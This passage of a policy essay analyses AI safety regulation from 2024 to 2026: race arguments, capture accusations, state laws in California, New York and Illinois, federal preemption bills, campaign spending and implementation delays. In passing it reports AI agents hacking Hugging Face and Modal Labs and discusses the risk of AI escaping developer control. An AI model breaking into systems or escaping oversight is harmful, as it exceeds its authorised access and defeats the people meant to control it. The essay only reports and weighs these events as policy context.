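If the chance is as low as Amodei thinks, the table supports his refusal to pause alone. But his pessimism could help bring about the outcome he expects. In a stag hunt, each side's choice depends on what it expects from the other, and Carlsmith warns that a government that assumes the other will defect may cause it to do so. Anthropic's insistence on American leadership could have this effect on Beijing.

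Amodei thinks China is more likely to slow down without signing anything. Democracies would limit their own development and use export controls and better security to hold China back, while the Chinese Communist Party would restrain its companies because powerful AI threatens its rule. This approach avoids the problem of trust, but it depends on a guess about what Chinese leaders fear. Export controls might also convince them that the Americans are still trying to win.

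A cruder agreement might be easier to verify. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build, since recursive self-improvement depends heavily on adding capacity. Inspectors can measure a power supply much more easily than they can judge a research project. But the limit would affect hospitals and shops that use AI as well as frontier research, and companies could still move existing chips from serving customers to research.

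The race argument is stronger against some precautions than others. A reporting duty has almost no effect on the American lead, and safety tests that take a few weeks shorten it slightly. The argument is strongest against a long pause by one country, which Amodei also opposes, so it's a poor reason to reject reporting or testing.

### Rules could protect the leading companies

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, which means getting regulators to serve companies' interests rather than the public's.

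A company can benefit from a rule without corrupting anyone. Suppose every AI developer must pay for a safety audit that costs $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of sales for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 20% for a start-up with $100 million. The start-up may give up or sell itself to the larger company, even if the audits are honest and useful. The large company also has more staff to advise the government on what the audits should cover, and it will naturally recommend the tests it already runs.

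Critics have questioned Anthropic's motives in particular. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing is weak evidence of a financial motive, because although a reputation for responsibility may attract investors, a warning that the company's main product could escape human control may put them off.

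Better evidence would come from cases where self-interest and concern about safety lead to different behaviour:

- **Thresholds.** A company trying to keep out small rivals would want rules that cover them. Amodei's federal proposal covers only companies at or near the frontier, which counts against this kind of capture, although the rules could still hold back a challenger that was about to catch up.
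- **Stricter rules than the company proposed.** A company that sincerely fears a catastrophe should accept a tougher law that binds its rivals equally. Anthropic's October draft would have let the government block a model only in extreme cases, so it counts against the company.
- **Costs accepted early.** Anthropic delayed training its next model when no law required it to. This is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, though a cynic could call it advertising.
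- **What the other leaders want.** If regulation protected all the leading companies, they should all be asking for it. Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the biggest donors to a political network that wants light regulation.

Together, these points make it unlikely that the leading companies are jointly trying to capture their regulators. They don't rule out that Anthropic wants rules that suit it better than they suit its competitors. Some people who complain about capture also have interests of their own. Venture capitalists own shares in companies that would have to comply with the rules. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) report in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that executives at Sacks' venture capital firm are directors of the political group Innovation Council Action.

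Whether a rule is good also doesn't depend on its supporters' motives. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they wanted less drinking and the bootleggers because they wanted less competition. The law would have the same effect on drinking whichever group wrote it. A lawmaker who suspects that Anthropic wants less competition can keep the audit and change who pays, for example by charging every company 0.04% of its revenue. The start-up would then pay $40,000, and the government or the larger companies would have to cover the rest.

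### Regulating only the risks that AI adds

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should regulate AI's marginal risk, meaning kinds of risk that existing technology doesn't pose and existing policy can't handle. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (December 2024), he pointed out that every computer system is already subject to rules built up over decades. Early computer worms did require governments to change their approach, but he thinks other attempts to make special rules for computing, such as requiring secret access points in encryption, failed or even weakened security.

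He also cites two false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2, was too dangerous to release, but much stronger models had since caused little harm. People later feared that fabricated videos would distort the 2024 presidential election, but he saw no meaningful example of this.

Comparing AI with what people could do before is clearly right for some dangers. If a chatbot gives someone instructions they could have found just as easily in a library, banning the answer won't make anyone much safer. The comparison also stops regulators from blaming AI for all online fraud, most of which would happen anyway.

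But the result depends on the baseline. Suppose each new model increases the chance of a successful attack by 5% over the previous one. A regulator who compares each model only with its predecessor may approve ten in a row because the added risk is always small. By then the chance of a successful attack has risen by 63%. The regulator should also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before the first of them.

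The number of people involved also matters, because small increases in each person's chance of success can add up. If help from AI raises an amateur's chance of carrying out some attack from 1% to 1.5%, and 10,000 amateurs try, that means 50 more successful attacks.

Casado's test also doesn't exclude the danger that most worries the signatories of the July statement. Older software can't decide to escape its developer's control, so AI adds nearly all of that risk. It was reasonable to call the risk hypothetical in 2024, but that is harder to justify after the Hugging Face break-in. Axios reports that the same agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found security flaws in widely used software that people had missed for nearly two decades. These events look a lot like the computer worms that Casado accepts as a good reason to change policy.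 They don't prove that AI could cause human extinction, but someone who applies his test today should support at least some new rules for AI agents.

### Delayed benefits and open models

Casado adds that AI already drives more safely than people and diagnoses better than doctors, so investing in it may do more for human welfare than restricting it. Trump told the United Nations that he wouldn't "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution." If they're right about the benefits, delay harms people whom AI would have cured or whose lives it would have made easier.

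Carlsmith's comparison of the deaths during a delay with the risk the delay removes can also be applied to particular measures. If superintelligence would save a million lives a year, a more modest assumption than his, the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day waiting period would lead to about 345,000 deaths. That is a terrible loss, but it's about 0.004% of the world's population, so the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.004 percentage points. A 30-year halt would lead to 30 million deaths and would have to lower the risk by almost 0.4 points.

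Under these assumptions, concern about delayed benefits is a weak argument against a short wait but a fairly serious one against a long halt. It is much stronger for someone who doesn't believe that waiting reduces the risk. People who are ill today may also object that the comparison trades their lives for a safety gain that nobody can measure.

Delay can carry other risks. Carlsmith mentions that AI progress might build up during a period of restraint and then arrive too suddenly for people to adapt. A badly run slowdown might also provoke a political backlash without making AI safer.

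Restrictions create a problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Universities and small companies use them because they can study the model directly and don't depend on a supplier who might raise prices or cut them off. A rule that requires developers to monitor every user, or to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, would in effect forbid open release and leave only a few large companies in control of the strongest models. Carlsmith, who takes the danger of AI seriously, also worries about concentrated power.

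Supporters of restrictions can reply that a developer can't recall an open model once it is released. Axios reports that open-weight models are catching up with the best closed ones, which puts advanced capabilities beyond the control of any company or government. Restricting only closed models therefore becomes less useful, but testing open models before anyone can copy them becomes more important.

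A reasonable compromise would set different rules for different levels of capability. Developers could freely publish models far below the frontier. For stronger ones, they could wait until a closed model with similar abilities had been in use for some months, so that defenders had time to find and repair the weaknesses it exposed. This would preserve most of the benefits of openness but always leave open developers a few months behind.

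### The money at stake

Good replies to these objections may not be enough, because a slowdown would cost powerful people a lot of money. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and a record third of the country's wealth is in those shares. If they fell by 15%, national wealth would fall by about 5%. Many of the people who lost money would be ordinary people with pensions, and they might blame the politicians responsible.

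Irwin and colleagues report that technology shares fell after the November 2026 midterm elections, before the new Congress had passed anything, because investors expected fewer data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity.

Companies that sell to AI developers have the same incentive. Roytburg reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears in Amodei's essay overblown. He may well believe it, but Nvidia would also lose sales if its customers trained fewer models.

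### Two campaign networks

Some of this money went into the midterms through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

The two main networks were Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the venture capitalists who founded Casado's firm, gave it $25 million each. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic, and Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated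 with Public First, on condition that the nonprofit not use the money for elections.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

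Both networks had some reason to be pleased with this result. Leading the Future had shown other legislators that writing an AI law could bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising, but it had not elected an opponent of regulation. Public First had lost despite outspending it by almost two to one. It's impossible to tell from one race how much the money mattered, since Lasher might have won anyway.

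After that, the networks became more careful. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Spending in safe seats can make a donor look more influential than it is. The AI networks copied this approach from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake's spokesman claimed it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. Molly White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) counts wins in all 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive races. A legislator who hears only about the 86 wins may fear the industry more than the evidence justifies.

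### What the midterms showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November, and the industry's campaign spending had poor results. In South Carolina's Senate race, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Hashim describes this as the only competitive race the network took part in.

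Other counts look even worse for the industry but are weaker evidence about AI. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by AI or cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the first 12 competitive races with a result. Cryptocurrency groups supplied most of the super PACs' money.

Safety groups shouldn't take too much credit either. Hashim writes that they "won big," but Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost. The Democratic victory was so large that a group's results depended heavily on which party's candidates it had backed. Legislators may have less reason to fear the industry, since its support couldn't save a candidate from a national swing. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

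Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about data centres helped the Democrats, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes their success partly to voters' anxiety about AI. Hashim thinks AI didn't decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Irwin and colleagues take a middle view, that AI added to voters' worries about the economy, corruption and a government that serves the rich.

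### Wide support and light weight

Opinion polls can make a law look easier to pass than it is. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But people who sincerely support a rule can still vote based on other issues, such as food prices.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 voters want guardrails on AI and 200 don't. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents choose a candidate mainly on this issue, a candidate who backs guardrails gains 8 votes and loses 20. If the share of supporters who vote on the issue rises to 3%, the same candidate gains 24 votes and still loses 20. The candidate now benefits from backing guardrails, even though nobody has changed their opinion of AI. Advocates may therefore gain more by persuading existing supporters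 to vote on the issue than by raising support from 80% to 85%.

Voters rejected data centres in 40 of the 41 ballot measures that put the question to them by itself. On the same day, by most accounts, few voters chose a candidate for Congress because of AI. But the complaints about data centres were mostly local, so a member of Congress could satisfy many of these voters by restricting construction, without ever voting on whether a company should test its models.

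## Getting a measure passed into law

A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans want safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Congress has yet to pass a law on the safety of frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one, but all three laws are much lighter than the bill California's legislature first approved.

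### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why lawmakers ignore an idea for years and then suddenly adopt it. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy, and concluded that three things have to come together. People in government must recognise a problem, often after an accident or a striking new figure. Somebody must have a workable proposal ready. And the politics must be favourable, which depends on elections, the public mood and organised interests.

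Problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately, and specialists may refine a proposal for years before anyone in power wants it. A policy window is the short period when an event or an election gives specialists a chance to attach their proposal to a problem lawmakers now care about. The window may close because attention moves on, supporters leave office or nobody has a proposal ready. It may also close because lawmakers pass something and feel they have dealt with the problem.

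Kingdon's account explains past laws better than it predicts new ones, since after any failure it is easy to decide that one of its three conditions was missing. But it's a good way to work out what a campaign still lacks.

### California tries twice

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, and certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying. It would also have created a state agency to oversee these developers, and required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

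By August, Wiener had conceded a good deal. The amended bill had no perjury clause and created no new agency. It required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that there wouldn't be one. The attorney general could now seek penalties only if a model had done harm or was about to. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI still opposed it.

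The legislature passed the amended bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He asked for more evidence and objected that a law covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security," because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In Kingdon's terms, Wiener had a proposal and a willing legislature, but Newsom accepted neither his account of the problem nor his remedy.

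SB 1047 was also unusually ambitious. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, finds that the European Union's legislators never considered two of its provisions, a mandatory shutdown power and duties for computing providers. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

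Newsom commissioned a report when he vetoed the bill. It came out in June 2025 and favoured transparency, outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An amendment in July 2025 would also have required them to hire outside evaluators, but the final text only requires them to disclose whether they used any.

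SB 53 also leaves out small models. An early version required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but the final law omits even that clause. Newsom therefore signed a law with the same narrow coverage he had criticised a year earlier, which suggests that the earlier bill's heavier duties were probably a bigger obstacle to his signature than its coverage.

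### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after its sponsors agreed to amend it the following year, a condition New York governors often set. The amendments replaced most of the act with text close to California's, removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

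The sponsors had also wanted to require outside audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that this requirement was "quietly stripped" during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The House had passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators had voted against it. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, but other technology companies did not. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

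The auditors only check whether a company follows its own published framework, and the duty doesn't begin until January 2028, which gives the auditing profession some time to prepare. The more serious weakness is that, as in California, each company sets its own standards. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, points out that a company could do everything it had promised and the model could still be "a risky thing to have out in the world." The NYU centre adds that some companies' promises are too vague to audit, such as a statement that they "may" consult outside experts. Such audits can even encourage vague promises, because it is easier to show that a company has broken a precise one.

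### What survived

The table compares the main duties in all three states. Details of the Illinois law come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Duty | California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | California SB 53, 2025 | New York RAISE, earlier versions | New York RAISE, as amended 2026 | Illinois SB 315, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework or protocol | Yes | Kept | Yes | Kept | Kept |
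| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | Dropped | No | No | No |
| No release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Dropped | Yes | Dropped | No |
| Outside audit | Yearly | Dropped | Yearly | Dropped | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Kept | Yes, at first | Dropped | Strengthened |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Duties for computing providers | Yes | Dropped | No | No | No |
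| Highest fine | 30% of the model's computing cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |

(All three laws in force or due to take effect shorten the reporting time to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.)

SB 53 was the basis for a stronger law in Illinois, but in New York it worked more like a limit. Illinois legislators took California's definitions and structure, which companies already knew, and could spend their effort on the audit and on an anonymous channel for employees who want to report a danger. In New York, Governor Hochul had a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, on her desk when California had just passed a lighter one that the industry could accept. She might have weakened the RAISE Act anyway, but it would have been harder without a model to copy.

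Illinois added ways to check what companies say about themselves, but the laws have not otherwise expanded, and no state has restored the ban on dangerous releases or the duty to be able to shut a model down. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow." Such a law has some value, because a company can no longer quietly abandon those practices when a rival gets ahead. The overlap with existing practice also explains why the companies agreed so readily. CSIS finds the same pattern across the country, with the most burdensome bills failing and the ones that became law mostly matching what the industry already does.

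Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill before he signed SB 53, so it would be unfair to blame SB 53 for California's lack of a stronger law. SB 53 gave Californians disclosure and whistleblower protection a year after they might have got much more, but the alternative was probably no law at all.

### The sponsors turn to the companies

On 3 September 2026 the laws' five lead sponsors publicly called on every frontier laboratory to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Their laws don't require this. The companies would negotiate the framework together, and third parties would verify compliance. It would last until progress on alignment and safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities.

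The five, who include Wiener, said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They asked the companies to do it because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but they didn't mean it to replace legislation.

That is a striking admission from people who had just spent up to three years passing laws on the subject. It also fits the table, in which nothing that survived would slow a company down. Nine days later the heads of the biggest companies endorsed a slower pace, but the steps Anthropic has taken since, such as its 14-day wait, are promises it made without negotiating with its rivals. State legislators can do little to help with such a negotiation because they can't exempt competitors from federal antitrust law.

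### Congress tries to clear the field

Congress could override all three state laws through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Companies like preemption because they would have one set of rules to follow instead of fifty. The case against it is that it would undo what the states have done if the federal rules are weak or don't exist, though the public would lose little if they are strong.

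In 2025 Republicans tried to block state AI laws with almost no federal rules to replace them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts how a clause in that summer's budget package would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters offered to cut this to five, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Republicans tried again with the annual defence bill and failed. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, as saying that both sides were "kind of dug in." In December Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

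The administration came closer to regulating in spring 2026. In April Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because it was so good at finding security flaws. The White House then considered making companies submit such models for review before release. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing them "after they've been proven safe," a version of the precautionary principle as strong as any in the Wingspread Statement. But the order Trump issued in June made the review voluntary.

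The same month, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft they called the Great American AI Act. It borrowed heavily from the state laws and went beyond Illinois on audits. Large developers would hire a federally licensed auditor every six months to judge whether their safeguards were *adequate*, which Wisor had found missing in Illinois. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them.

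The Institute for Law & AI called this bill the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it as written. It thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step."

On 23 July the draft became the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements include independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with lighter duties for smaller developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors had good timing, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only days earlier. The proposal had been written before the break-in, so it was ready when people began to look for one.

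By mid-September, after the company heads' statements, Congress had a recognised problem and several proposals, with the Sanders-Casar bill soon to follow. But the politics were unfavourable. An Associated Press story published by PBS News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington."

### Anthropic's draft

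Anthropic's own bill leaked on 16 October. In June the company had asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous AI systems, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The leaked bill included such a power but made it very hard to use.

Under the draft bill, a risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, as well as large enough to meet the damage threshold, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Most cases could depend on whether the risk was imminent. Suppose a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but nobody may try for months. On the day of release, a judge could accept everything the experts said about the model and still find that no attack was imminent.

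*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes two further obstacles. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or to the evaluators who had examined the model. The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm of not blocking the model. If a model has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of damage and blocking it would cost $1 billion, the expected damage is $2 billion, twice the cost of the order. Yet the draft only requires the judge to consider the cost.

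The evaluators would be weaker than under the FRONTIER Act because they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

The two bills treat preemption mostly alike, as both would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and leave child-safety laws alone. But Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. And the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, so with the state laws gone, only another act of Congress could make the rules stricter.

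The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and a company in that position has good reason to want a judge involved, because it has grounds to fear that officials would use a safety power to punish it. But a law can protect companies from abuse without making the government win its whole case before it acts. The law could let an agency hold a model back for, say, 30 days, after which the hold would lapse unless a judge extended it. The judge would weigh the harm on both sides when deciding whether to extend it.

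Hashim also says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. But he thinks the weak audits and the obstacles to blocking a model outweigh these improvements, and that the timing makes this worse. Accidents over the summer had improved the prospects for a stronger law, and he warned that Anthropic's bill could end that opportunity.

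Anthropic retreated within days. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Amodei's November essay then proposed a much broader power to block models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that on 7 December he said he had never read the leaked text, that some congressional offices had asked for it, and that his staff had gone further than they were meant to. His account may well be true, but lawmakers had a bill weaker than the policy he was asking for in public, and people who work in Congress use legislative text far more than essays.

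### The new Congress

The November elections supplied part of what had been missing, since Democrats will control both houses from January. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, so the FRONTIER Act's supporters will have to reintroduce it, probably in a changed form.

In the House, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran are starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Newsweek describes as the first devoted to the risks of advanced AI. Whitesides says people too often present the choice as doing nothing or banning AI. A caucus is an informal group with no power to write law or summon witnesses, but its members can agree on a text and count votes for it before the formal process begins, which is useful for a bill that needs support from both parties.

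Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, wants to go much further. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that on 6 December she called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China. Her support is significant because, unlike Sanders, who has long stood to the left of most Democrats, she is a former CIA analyst who presents the pause as a matter of national security. She has not yet explained what would end the pause.

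She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. This idea has received less attention than the pause but may be easier to achieve. The atomic committee could send bills directly to both chambers, and its members built up expertise that most legislators lacked. Critics later accused it of promoting the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A committee on AI would face the same temptation, and the AI industry is much richer than the nuclear industry was.

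Some people in Congress expect none of this to work. Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving the House, wrote in reply to Amodei, "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it." He said that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and pay for politicians' campaigns.

The president is a more definite obstacle because he can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so passing a strong law before then would take either many Republican votes or Trump changing his mind, perhaps after a serious accident.

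### A modest law now or a strong one later

Advocates therefore have to decide whether to accept a modest law or hold out for a strong one. To use invented values, suppose no law exists yet, a modest law is worth 3, a strong one is worth 10, and holding out brings a 40% chance of the strong law. Holding out is then worth 4. Passing the modest law is worth 3 plus 7 times the chance of replacing it with the strong one later. The modest law is the better choice if that chance is above about 14%.

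California was in roughly this position in 2025. SB 53 would have been worth passing even if it had made legislators much less interested in a stronger bill.

The calculation changes if a modest federal law would preempt state laws. Suppose the state laws are worth 2 and the federal law that would replace them is worth 3. Holding out keeps the state laws and a 40% chance of a strong law that would add 8, so its expected value is 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.2. Passing the modest law is better only if it leaves at least a 31% chance of passing the strong one later. If the modest law left the state laws in force, and the two together were worth 4, a 20% chance would be enough.

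| Starting point | Chance of a strong law if advocates hold out | Chance that must remain after a modest law |
|---|---|---|
| No existing law | 40% | 14% |
| State laws stay in force | 40% | 20% |
| State laws overridden | 40% | 31% |
| State laws overridden | 70% | 66% |

The last row may explain some of the anger at Anthropic's draft. To people who thought the summer's accidents had made a strong law likely, even a small reduction in its chances was unacceptable. Anyone who expects Trump to veto every strong bill until 2029 should think such a law far less likely and be more willing to compromise.

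The example leaves out time, which favours the modest law. It starts working at once, and holding out for a stronger law does more harm if AI is improving as fast as METR estimates. But the modest law Trump would sign would probably override state laws, since his administration asked Congress in March for a light national framework that did so. The realistic bargain in 2027 is therefore some federal rules in exchange for preemption.

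Whether a federal law that preempts state rules is a good bargain depends less on how strict its rules are at first than on who can change them. Such a law is worth accepting early if its preemption expires after a few years, as in the June draft, and if an agency can tighten the rules in the meantime. Illinois lets companies follow a federal standard in place of its own only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous. Congress could override that condition, but its members would have to vote openly for weaker audits than Illinois already has.

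## Carrying out a law once it is passed

A law can stall after it passes, even when nobody opposes it, because somebody still has to hire inspectors, write guidance and decide the first cases.

### Seventy approvals in Oakland

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, promised about $23 million for public works and business loans in Oakland, California. It hoped to create about 3,000 jobs, mostly for unemployed people from minority groups. The city, the port and local employers welcomed the money, but three years later the agency had spent only about $3 million of it.

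Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation*, first published in 1973, is the classic study of what went wrong. The people involved agreed on the goal and nobody sabotaged the programme, but they had different priorities, budgets and rules, and they had to keep reaching agreement with each other. The agency and the port, for example, argued for years over the rising cost of an aircraft hangar. *The EDA in Oakland*, a later look back at the book, recounts that Pressman and Wildavsky called the underlying problem "the complexity of joint action."

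They counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. If the agreements are independent and each has probability *p*, the chance of getting all of them is *p*⁷⁰, which is about 49% when *p* is 99% and about 3% when *p* is 95%.

In 1982 Elinor Bowen replied that these figures are too pessimistic, because approvals aren't independent and the people running a programme can improve the odds. They can ask again after a refusal. If they get one retry at the same 95% odds, each approval fails only one time in 400, and the chance of getting all 70 rises to 84%. They can also bundle approvals into packages, and ten packages with 95% odds each have a 60% chance of all going through. Early approvals can make later ones easier to get, and the people running the programme can drop the parts that need the most approvals.

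Ernest Alexander's *Improbable Implementation* (1989) added that the probabilities had no empirical basis. The formula is a poor forecast, but still a good reason to count the approvals a law needs before passing it. The formula also leaves out delay. If 70 approvals take two weeks each, one after another, a programme needs 140 weeks even if everybody says yes, and for AI a delay that long could be as bad as a refusal.

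### The AI Act's timetable

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Bans on certain uses, such as harmful manipulation, applied from February 2025, and duties on developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025.

Developers needed guidance on what those duties meant in practice, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice. The Commission published it in July 2025, about two months late and only weeks before the duties began. Most leading Western developers signed it. According to Tech Policy Press, Meta refused and X signed only the chapter on safety and security. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information, which gives them some reason to join.

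The rollout of the rules for high-risk systems went worse. These are AI systems used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing whom to hire, or built into products such as medical devices. The law requires them to be accurate, secure and open to human oversight, and European standards bodies were to turn those requirements into technical standards that companies could follow. The Commission asked for the standards in 2023, but they still weren't ready as the deadline of 2 August 2026 approached.

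In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It told national governments in a presentation the next month that the old timetable "did not match the time required for the implementation processes" (Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025)). It wanted the high-risk rules to begin once it had confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and to apply from a final date regardless. This was a sensible way to write a starting condition, because a late agency could not postpone the rules forever. But companies would not have known the starting date long in advance. Ireland was among the governments that preferred fixed dates, and the final law has them.

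The amendments were signed on 8 July and took effect on 27 July, only six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until then, companies had to prepare for a deadline that would probably move but might not. Those that gambled on a delay saved money, while those that prepared early spent it sooner than they needed to, and both will remember this when the next deadline approaches.

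| Part of the AI Act | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | On time |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | On time, but with no power to enforce them for a year |
| Commission's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | On time; rules of procedure eight days later |
| National test schemes for new AI products | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 August 2027 |
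| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The rules on models mostly kept to the timetable, while the rules on high-risk uses slipped. Pressman and Wildavsky's argument helps explain the difference. One office in Brussels enforces the rules on models, but the high-risk rules depend on standards bodies, product inspectors and supervisors in 27 countries. If each country had a 95% chance of setting up its supervisor on time, the chance of all 27 doing so would be 25%.

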